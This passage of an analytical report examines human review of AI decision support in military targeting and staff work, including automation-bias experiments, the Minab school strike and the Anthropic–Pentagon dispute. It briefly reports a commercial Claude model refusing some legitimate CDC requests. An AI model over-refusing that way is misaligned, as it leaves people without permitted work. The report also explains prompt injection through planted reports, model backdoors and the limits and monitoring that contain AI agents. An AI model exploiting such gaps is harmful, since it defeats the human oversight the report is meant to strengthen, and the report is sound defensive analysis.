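The study's size and participants make it the best evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever the machine recommends. But a preference for human sources doesn't show that officers can spot bad targets. An officer can reject more of the machine's recommendations and still approve the wrong ones, if the rejected strikes are as likely to be sound as the approved ones. The vanishing gap shows that detail made people treat the machine like a human source, which is an improvement only if the machine is as reliable as one. Shereshevsky himself calls this a single study with clear limitations.

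In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that neither the presence nor the accuracy of labels imitating image-recognition software made a statistically significant difference to decisions about whether to shoot. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian officer cadets and trainees twelve clips each, as if through the camera of a remote-controlled gun. In each clip an unknown person approached or passed friendly troops, carrying either a weapon or something harmless such as a phone. The rules allowed participants to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels, and some of the labels were wrong.

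Correct labels did not noticeably improve the cadets' decisions overall, although there was room for improvement. In the sharper footage of one scenario, the study's estimates imply that the cadets decided correctly about nine times in ten when the person carried a rifle, but only about three times in ten when the person carried a camera. The analysis averaged the labels' effect over all the clips in a series, so it could have missed a benefit confined to the harmless objects. A sample of 81 people is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers told participants that the labels might be wrong. Dobos and colleagues think that this made some participants sceptical, and that people tend to prefer what they can see for themselves.

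### Advice that is hard to check

People seem to defer to the machine more when they cannot easily see the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation designed to leave them uncertain. A robot, physical or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed. Participants reversed their own identifications when it disagreed, even though its disagreement was random. They trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one.

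That result is compatible with the Australian one because the tasks differed. The Australian cadets watched the scene throughout and could ignore the label. Holbrook's participants were unsure of their own judgement and received a confident second opinion, which puts them much closer to the position of an analyst who has not read the reports behind a summary.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied advice on a question with no agreed answer. For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a humanoid robot assistant and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. The assistant recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share was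 49 percent with the robot and 48 percent with the human assistant.

The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original choice. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some participants may have changed their answers because they were asked again. It also could not test whether participants caught errors, because it did not mark any choice as wrong. Still, half of these future officers changed a judgement about mass death after reading a short recommendation, and an adviser that consistently favoured escalation could influence them in the same way.

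| Study | Participants | Machine's contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Friend-or-enemy verdict | Automation bias greatest among people with a little AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Same | 8.3% and 18.2% switched to wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Information for strike decisions | Less willing to approve than with human sources; more detail removed the gap |
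| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian officer cadets | Labels on video | No significant effect, right or wrong |
| Holbrook and colleagues | People in two simulated threat tasks | Random disagreement | Participants reversed their identifications |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Written moral advice | About half shifted, whether the adviser was robot or human |

### Twenty seconds a target

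Evidence from real targeting is much weaker. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about AI systems, including one called Lavender, that the army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*. Another said the machine "did it coldly", which made the work easier after the losses of 7 October.

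Other accounts dispute this. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post article, judge that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. War on the Rocks calls the reporting "politically contested". According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the Israeli military says it aims for a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike.

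The Israeli statement concerns Habsora, known in English as the Gospel, which proposes locations to attack. It does not directly address testimony about Lavender, which identified people. A match between analyst and machine is real evidence if the analyst reaches a conclusion before seeing the machine's. An analyst who sees the machine's recommendation first can achieve a complete match every time by approving everything.

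The explanation based on accepted confidence levels is hardly more reassuring about human review. If commanders decide that a certain rate of misidentification is tolerable, an analyst who follows the procedure will pass those errors on even if unbiased. Kahn and colleagues similarly write in their conclusion that standing procedures could direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a problem that an experiment on individual judgement would not detect.

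The testimony of six officers cannot establish how most reviewers behaved, but the Israeli experiment does not refute it. The experiment's participants judged scenarios in a study, not a queue of real targets, and some may have been more careful because researchers were watching. Dobos and colleagues describe another mechanism, moral buffering, in which people hand a painful decision to a machine because doing so spreads the blame. High stakes made the participants warier of the machine, but in a war, high stakes may make people more willing to rely on it.

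### The school in Minab

The 2026 campaign against Iran raised the pace of targeting further. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Maven had already reduced the number of people needed for targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to a targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff.

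Nobody has published how many people prepared the Iranian targets, but staffing greatly affects the time available for each one. On twelve-hour shifts, 2,000 people could spend 24 hours of work on each of 1,000 targets in a day, while 20 people could spend about 14 minutes.

On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March. Officials said in October that the inquiry had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released the report by early December. The findings are public only through anonymous officials, who told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November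 midterms*.

The US military's main targeting database had for years listed the Minab school site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Walls separated the school from the military compound by about 2017, and images from the next year showed a football field and children's markings. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a separate system, and the targeting database kept the old entry. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* gives this account from Bloomberg's reporting. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years without updating the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

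Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory intelligence, officials said. It did not, and there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had helped to cut much of the target preparation from hours of staff work to minutes, and that no one from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, which had suffered staff cuts, reviewed the site.

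If the officials' account is right, this was an error of omission, the kind that the aircraft test could not measure. People would have assumed the intelligence was sound because the machine flagged no problem, rather than overriding their own judgement to follow a wrong recommendation. The reported findings concern Maven as a whole and do not attribute the error to the language model within it.

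People working without AI might also have hit the school, because they would have started from the same database entry. But an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, so a person with enough time and an independent source could see that something was wrong. The speed of the campaign left reviewers much less time, and the analyst's note was hidden from them because the two systems were separate.

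*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior American officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers trusted AI in strategic decisions more when it was precise, was used for non-lethal purposes, and was subject to international oversight and a degree of human control. The survey measured the officers' attitudes, not their ability to catch errors, but it suggests another way that gaps in review persist. If a commander trusts a target list because an analyst controls the process, and the analyst trusts it because they assume the software would have flagged any problem, the commander is relying on a check that the analyst has not made.

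Shereshevsky raises a different worry about pace, which would remain even if reviewers caught every error. He imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. The laws of war permit but do not require attacks on lawful targets, and armies have often held back partly because they could not attack everything. A careful reviewer who asks only whether each target is lawful would approve all the AI system's targets. He presents this as a theoretical argument and offers no data.

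### The USS Vincennes

Human reviewers can also cause deaths by rejecting correct output. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own wrong judgement.

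The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, acted on software that had misidentified friendly aircraft. A general order to distrust the software might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the airliner. In both cases the crew had little time and no quick way to find out which reading was right. Two accidents cannot show how often either failure occurs, but they do show that distrusting the software does not always make a crew safer.

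### Reading a model's draft under pressure

The experiments are easier on reviewers than a headquarters would be in several ways. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and involved ten timed decisions, whereas staff in an operations room work through the night and have other tasks. Cadets might do far worse than 8.3 percent at the end of a shift, but none of these experiments tested that.

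A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People also miss more errors when errors are rare, so reviewers of a good model will probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes than the aircraft test suggests.

Generated text is also harder to check than the classification of an aircraft. Participants could compare three features of the aircraft with a guide, but someone reviewing a summary has to decide which of its many statements to look up.

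In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information made personnel as willing to act on the system's advice as on a human officer's. A language model can supply detail for any recommendation, and its reasons for a wrong target will read as well as its reasons for a right one. Links to original intercepts or images give officers evidence they can check, but details written by the model may raise approval without improving judgement. The experiment used a replica of an existing targeting system, so it does not establish how officers would respond to text written by a language model.

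None of these experiments asked military personnel to find mistakes in text that a language model had written. The closest was the study by Tossell and colleagues, which used written advice from a robot, but on a dilemma with no correct answer. The war games that compared national security experts with language models measured whether the two made similar choices, and nobody reviewed the models' advice. A headquarters that introduces human review of generated summaries therefore has no published miss rate for that task, and the figures from the aircraft test are more likely to overstate than understate how well its reviewers would perform.

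## Designing the review step and limiting what the model may do

A headquarters without a published miss rate for its own task has to design its review on indirect evidence. It can make the model's errors easier to notice and limit the damage from those that reviewers miss. Better review takes staff time every day, while limits on what the model may do require engineering work up front and remove some of what made the tool attractive.

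### Where people check

In their report for Wharton's Mack Institute, Stiles and Netessine want people at both the input and the output. The table compares these two positions for the brigade's overnight summary. Its entries follow from how the system works, and nobody has tested them on real reviewers.

| Fault | Person checking incoming reports | Person checking the draft |
|---|---|---|
| False report from a captured radio | May notice that it clashes with other reports | Probably misses it, because the draft matches the report |
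| Instructions hidden in a document | Sees them only if the software displays hidden text | Notices only if the result looks odd |
| False entry planted in the bridge database months ago | Misses it, because it did not arrive tonight | Needs a source other than the database |
| Backdoor in the model | Misses it | Notices only if the trigger produces something visibly wrong |
| Load limit that the model invented | Misses it | Can catch it by opening the patrol's report |
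| Report that the search software skipped | Misses it, because the report arrived normally | Needs a list of the reports that the model did not use |
| Extra action by an agent | Misses it | Needs a record of the agent's actions |

Checking the draft is the better choice for a unit that worries mainly about the model's own mistakes. Checking incoming data mostly helps against deception, and only if it covers the right data. Stiles and Netessine name isolated, rarely monitored data stores as a particular weakness, since a model may later retrieve from them. Someone reading new reports never looks at those stores, but software can list every entry that changed in the past week, and a person can read that list in a few minutes.

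Checking sixty reports at one minute each takes an hour, and checking a page of thirty statements at two minutes each takes another. If a brigade requires both checks but can spare only one analyst-hour, the analyst will have to rush them. Checking only the reports from outside the usual network would save time, but it would miss false reports sent from a captured radio on that network.

If the same analyst reads the night's reports and reviews the model's draft, she is much more likely to notice when the draft leaves one out. But if she believed a false report when she first read it, she will believe it again in the draft.

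### Evidence that did not come through the model

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive for defence projects that use AI. Where an AI system advises an operator, the ministry recommends that teams identify other sources of the same information, and where those sources came from, to learn how much the AI influences the decision. If the operator has no other source, the AI's advice largely determines the decision.

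The analyst needs a screen that opens the patrol's original message next to the sentence that relies on it, and a phone number for the engineers who inspected the bridge. She also has to be able to reach the source in the time she has. In the Minab case, an analyst had recorded the changes to the school site, but in a system separate from the targeting database. Teams should also trace each source to its origin, because a map and a database copied from the same old survey are only one source.

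It probably helps if the reviewer forms a view before she sees the draft. Writing the whole summary first would amount to not using the model, but she could spend ten minutes on the messages from the most important patrols and note what she expects the summary to contain. If the unsafe bridge is on her list but missing from the draft, she will ask why. Checking the draft line by line would not reveal the omission. The evidence for this order is thin. All participants in the West Point experiment answered before they saw any advice, so the experiment can't show whether that order works better than another.

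### Time for each item

*The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI* (Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues, 2026), a human-factors paper led by the US Army Research Laboratory, warns that experts may need additional conscious effort to verify AI output. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and argues that "human on the loop" oversight collapses under realistic conditions, partly because there is less time to decide. The paper argues this without measuring it, but simple arithmetic supports the worry.

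Suppose a corps headquarters has two analysts on duty for ten hours each and reserves a third of their time for corrections. That leaves about 13 hours for checking, enough for 400 entries at two minutes each. If 1,000 entries arrive and the analysts must check them all, they have 48 seconds for each. The headquarters could instead have them check 400 properly and mark the other 600 as unchecked, so that planners know to verify those entries before relying on them. Those 600 entries would be fully automated, and it is better to acknowledge this than to have reviewers sign for checks they did not have time to do.

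A fixed rule could choose the 400 entries for review by picking every entry that mentions a bridge, a minefield or civilians, then filling the remaining places at random. Ordinary software should apply the rule, because text planted in an entry could steer a model into leaving that entry unchecked. The rule will still miss an entry where a patrol wrote "crossing" instead of "bridge". Planners may also stop noticing the "unchecked" mark once they have seen it a few hundred times.

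### Test records and explanations

Cadets at West Point followed advice more often when its source was labelled "extensively tested", although the label gave no information about whether the advice was right. A headquarters can write a more useful label by giving results for the task at hand, such as "wrong status for 9 of 400 bridges in the June exercise". One overall score is a poor substitute. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but a range that wide is reason enough to ask for figures on the actual task.

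The UK's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for putting JSP 936 into practice. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes its templates for model cards and system cards. A model card is a short document on a model's purpose, performance and risks, and a system card covers the whole system around the model. These cards suit buyers and engineers, but an analyst with 48 seconds to review an output needs a one-line summary on her screen. That line needs a date and a version number because it no longer applies once the supplier changes the model.

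The value of explanations is harder to judge. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision, and emphasizes testing instead. That approach seems right for language models. Explanations made Israeli personnel less averse to the machine's advice, which helps only when the advice is sound.

Schaefer and colleagues draw on a framework with three levels of transparency: what the system is doing and plans to do, how it reasoned, and what it expects to happen. They present it as a way to build trust, but a reviewer should care more about which levels she can check. She can check some of what the system did, because software can log which reports the model opened and which searches failed without relying on the model's own account. The reasoning is more text from the model, so she cannot check it in the same way.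 She can check predictions against events, but usually too late for the decision at hand.

A useful explanation gives the reviewer something to look up. "Patrol 14, 03:10, cracked pier" points her to a specific message, but "Assessed as open on the basis of consistent reporting" gives her nothing to check and may make her feel that somebody has already looked.

### Training reviewers to question the machine

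The most encouraging evidence on training is an experiment with 156 participants, part of a doctoral dissertation on automation bias in military cyber-intelligence work. The tasks used intelligence from intercepted signals, imagery and public sources, at two levels of ambiguity. The experiment compared a control group with groups that used adversarial questioning (challenging the machine's conclusion as an opponent would), generated alternative scenarios or used aids for reasoning about probability.

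Adversarial questioning did best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and its advantage was larger when the evidence was ambiguous. Accuracy includes accepting correct advice, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the gain unless most of the advice was wrong.

The reported effect size of 1.30 standard deviations implies that individual scores typically varied by about 10 points. If the four groups were the same size, each had 39 people, and the result would fit a true gain of about 9 to 17 points. Effects this large often shrink when other researchers repeat an experiment. Real reviewers would also have to keep asking the questions after hundreds of entries in a day. If the questions double the time per entry, the two analysts can check 200 entries instead of 400.

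The review questions also have to send the analyst to sources outside the model, because asking the assistant whether it is sure produces more generated text. An analyst who asks which report would prove that the bridge is closed, and then looks for that report, may find information the model was never given.

Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point study, told Defense One (2026) that its results suggest training against automation bias could work. The study cannot show that training caused the difference between cadets and the public, so his comment is best treated as a reason to test such training in an experiment. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes a course for officers built around a fictional operation in which an adversary distorts the information they receive. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly says it is essential for training to include unusual cases that force a team back to other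 ways of working.

A cheaper addition is to plant known errors in the daily queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The idea is the same as in the medical labelling experiment, where people missed fewer cancerous cells after recent feedback on many of them. Software must remove the planted errors before the page goes out, and the errors need to vary, or reviewers will learn to spot those and little else.

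Training has limits as well. Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer for US Army Intelligence, said the workforce did not yet fully understand how to use the technology and that retraining alone does not build expertise, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps* (2026). He was speaking mostly about the technical staff who tune and run models, who would also have to build the limits described below.

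### A language model in Marine Corps planning teams

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year, and in four of them a few students had access to a language model. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate, describes what happened, using student surveys and the vendor's usage data.

Students used the model mostly in mission analysis, the early step in which a team works out what its task requires. They used it less in later steps, although those who kept using it reported better answers. They also used it mainly outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when he had to play a sustainment or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and often found the model's answers redundant. Members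 of small teams tended to ask one another instead of the model. Many beginners got frustrated when they could not turn a prompt into a useful product.

The model therefore changed the teams' work less than one might expect, mostly supplying background knowledge near the start. This complicates review because people relied on the model most where they were least able to check it. An artilleryman who asks for a division's daily fuel consumption will probably accept any plausible number, and later steps of the plan will depend on it. The logistics specialist should check that answer, even though she didn't ask the question.

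Chapa and Cantu recommend prepared prompts and fixed checkpoints where a team must bring the model's output into mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and the risk assessment. They also want members to compare their own analysis with the model's. They want to get more use out of the tool, but a team that has done its own analysis first is also better able to notice a bad answer. The exercises can't show whether teams would notice one, because Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and usage data and did not count errors or compare the quality of plans.

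### Limits that hold when nobody notices the error

An analyst at the end of a night shift will miss things she would catch at noon. Engineers can limit what the model can do after her review, and those limits hold however tired she is.

The brigade's assistant only needs to read reports and write a draft, so engineers can give it an account without the analyst's rights to send email or edit the bridge database. If a report contains hidden instructions to forward the night's messages to an outside address, the assistant cannot carry them out because it has no email tool. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because planted text can override a line in the system prompt that forbids sending email.

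Permissions also have to cover combinations of data, because an assistant that can read several sets of records, each harmless alone, may reveal a secret by combining them. A tool that schedules repairs needs maintenance and supply records, but probably not deployment plans. Users tend to undo such limits by repeatedly asking for more access for convenience, so somebody has to revoke permissions as well as grant them.

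The UK Ministry of Defence requires limits on what a system does, in space, time or function, partly because they make the risk easier to quantify. Suppose an agent that defends a network may block any address for ten minutes, but may block no more than 20 in any hour and may never block a radar feed. Whatever mistakes it makes, it can never have more than 20 addresses blocked at once, or more than about three on average over a day. But an enemy could use up the 20 blocks with decoys just before the real intrusion.

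Prompt injection requires a different limit, keeping untrusted documents away from any model that has tools. A reading model without tools reads the patrol report and fills in a form with the bridge's number, status and load limit. Ordinary software rejects anything that doesn't fit, such as a sentence where a number belongs. An acting model, which can query databases, receives only the form. Hidden instructions in the report can still make the reading model enter "open" for a closed bridge, but they never reach the acting model. The form also loses detail. It has no box for a patrol's remark that the bridge looked sound but local drivers avoided it, and adding a free-text box would give hidden instructions a way to reach the acting model.

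Records of where data came from help most after an attack has been discovered. They don't expose deliberately false reports from a source that everyone still trusts. If the brigade learns at dawn that the enemy captured a radio at two in the morning, it can withdraw every entry that depends on that radio. Without such records, it has to doubt the whole night's work. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to assure and record provenance from data collection until the AI takes the data in. With a summarising tool, the record must also cover the output, since one sentence may merge five reports. Software rather than the model should attach the report numbers where possible, because a model can get its own citations wrong.

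Reversible actions, such as a block that expires by itself or a database change that the software holds for an hour before applying, give people time to notice a mistake. But an action that is easy to reverse in the software can have permanent effects in the field. Even if unblocking a radar feed takes a second, aircraft may have passed during the ten minutes it was down. Similarly, correcting a summary doesn't bring back a convoy that left because of the error unless someone also tells the convoy.

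A second system can catch errors if it uses different data. Schaefer and colleagues describe a concept in which small sensors pick up vehicle sounds and ground vibrations, and a detection sends a drone to look. A loudspeaker playing engine noise might fool the microphones, and a plywood tank might fool the camera, but the enemy would need both in the same place. The dissertation that tested adversarial questioning offers some support for this idea. In its 50 exercises between attacking and defending teams, analysts and AI together scored 71 percent on detection, against 46 percent for analysts alone and 39 percent for AI alone. If analysts and AI had missed attacks independently of each other, they would have caught about 67 percent between them. The figures cover only detection, and two detectors will raise more false alarms than one.

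### Task Force Lexington: agents as new operators

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build and train agents for its network operations. It has eight to ten members and needed about 45 days to produce agents that mimic human work routines, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’ in* (2026). By October it had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents.

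The task force treats each agent like a newly arrived operator. An agent gets a work role and a job qualification record, trains, and then goes on a mission while a human watches, as Lieutenant General Eubank described in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). People correct its mistakes and it retrains. Agents work first in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the live network, and later on the Army's own part of the network, under limits that the command gradually loosens (Lawrence, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). A governance board within the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised (Ceder, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, 2026). As of October, the board had released none from human checks.

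The order is sensible because the command grants permission one task at a time and early mistakes happen where they can do little harm. It is less clear whether humans can keep up with the checking. Eubank said that in two days an agent could finish work that took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is roughly 125 working days, so each day of the agent's output equals about 62 days of the officer's. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, one agent needs about six full-time checkers. The officer probably had other duties, which would lower the figure, but a daily check-in with the human team can hardly cover more than a sample of the agent's work.

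Comparing an agent with a new operator can also mislead. Examiners assume that a person who handles hard tasks can handle easy ones, but this may not hold for agents. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, strongly favours qualifying agents as subordinates, yet he cites contrary test results from the evaluator METR. Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A board therefore has to test each task it releases, because an agent that succeeds at hunting intruders may still close a simple ticket incorrectly. Retraining an agent after a mistake also makes it somewhat different from the agent that qualified.

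Eubank said the command had avoided commercial frontier models because of the cost of using them and a lack of governance. This makes it less dependent on the suppliers that other headquarters rely on. But the published figures on resistance to prompt injection are for those suppliers' models, so they are of little use in judging the command's agents.

### How JSP 936 compares

The British directive has much the same requirements but involves more paperwork. Teams must analyse how they divide functions between people and AI at every level of autonomy. After an update they must test old behaviour as well as new, which would apply each time an agent retrained. The ministry also places approval further from the people who want the tool. Depending on the risk that remains after safeguards, a project may need consent from a defence-wide committee, a top official or a minister, whereas Army Cyber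 Command's board sits inside the command that benefits from the speed.

The directive requires ("must") limits on the model's behaviour and records of provenance. It only recommends ("should") that operators have independent sources and that an expert check output supporting important or risky decisions. Being stricter about the limits makes sense because little is known about how often reviewers miss errors. But a project could comply fully and still leave its reviewer with nothing to check the model's output against.

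The ministry concedes that the directive in many ways describes an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It also exempts common office software where the resulting material carries little risk, though users remain responsible for checking the output. An office that uses such software to draft the overnight summary could easily decide that the exemption applies.

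## Going without generative AI, permanently or as a fallback

Instead of improving review or tightening limits, a headquarters can leave the model out of a task. It can exclude generative AI from the task permanently, or switch it off temporarily when the network is down, an attacker has corrupted the data or the supplier is no longer available. Separately, it can keep staff in practice at doing the work by hand. That practice has to start long before an outage, because analysts can't be trained during one.

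### Nuclear launch decisions

Governments have been clearest about human control of nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The later informal understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi covers major military operations in general.

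The case for excluding generative AI is unusually strong for nuclear launch decisions. Nobody can take back a launch, and there is no record of past launch decisions from which to estimate how often a model would be wrong. War games are a poor substitute, and the models in Payne's war games rarely avoided nuclear use. Experience with older warning systems also favours a human decision. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, a reason that came from outside the warning system. That is only one case, and another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine.

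The Lima commitment covers only the decision itself, so a president could read a model's summary of the warning data, give the order and still have kept human control. The US commitment of 2022 went further and promised a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Even that would let a model draft a warning assessment for an officer to approve, with all the weaknesses of human review. Keeping generative AI out of the whole task would also mean keeping model-written text out of the assessment, which neither commitment requires.

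Hill and Gerras (2026) make the opposing argument in the second part of a series on AI and military decisions, published at the US Army War College. In their introduction, the editors ask whether an AI programmed to minimise risk to people might make more compassionate nuclear decisions than a leader whom AI merely assists. The article itself is about fast conventional warfare. Hill and Gerras think sensors and drones will demand more decisions than people can make, so decisions will queue. They expect officers to respond by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without checking, or changing the system's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. The machine would then decide in practice, even though a person remained formally in the loop. They conclude that lethal systems acting without people are probably inevitable.

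This is a persuasive criticism of hurried review, although it rests mainly on reasoning and the testimony about Lavender. It applies poorly to nuclear launch, because the problem it describes comes from the volume of decisions and a launch is a single decision. A president may have only minutes to decide while missiles are in flight, but forces that can survive a first strike reduce the need to decide in those minutes, without handing the decision to a machine. The suggestion about compassion also assumes that someone has specified "risk to people" correctly and that the enemy has not fed the system false data.

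### Two tasks that Anthropic would not supply

A supplier can also bar the military from using its model for certain tasks, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a dedicated version, Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026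 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that select and attack targets without people, although such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable, but it had not accepted. He objected to surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Better models would weaken his objection to autonomous weapons but make surveillance more intrusive, so only the surveillance refusal is a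 permanent exclusion in principle.

Hegseth had met the company two days earlier. He called its concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Officials also argued that law and policy already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. That is doubtful for autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 does not ban.

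The Pentagon also had a practical worry that applies to any unit relying on someone else's model. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A crew with one minute to decide would not have time for that call. Restrictions can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government on a fix. The agency was not using the version built for government, but a refusal at the wrong moment would still leave a headquarters without the tool for that task.

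### From an ultimatum to two court rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated its model as essential, and Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation the same afternoon and made it formal on 3 March. The next morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

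Michael warned in a four-page justification that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted him. Anthropic hands over a finished model and then cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. An update requires a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Government lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. By the same reasoning, replacing Claude with another company's model does little to protect a headquarters from hidden backdoors.

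Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. The table draws on the California order and on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
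| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two judges to one |

The courts also described the restrictions differently. The California judge treated the ban on the two uses as a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The Washington majority stressed that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and held that this could count as manipulating the product. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model's trained refusals may not match the contract. The trained refusals matter more to a military buyer, since they can stop a task without anyone at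 the company deciding to. Testing can find many of them before the model goes into use.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The majority replied that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

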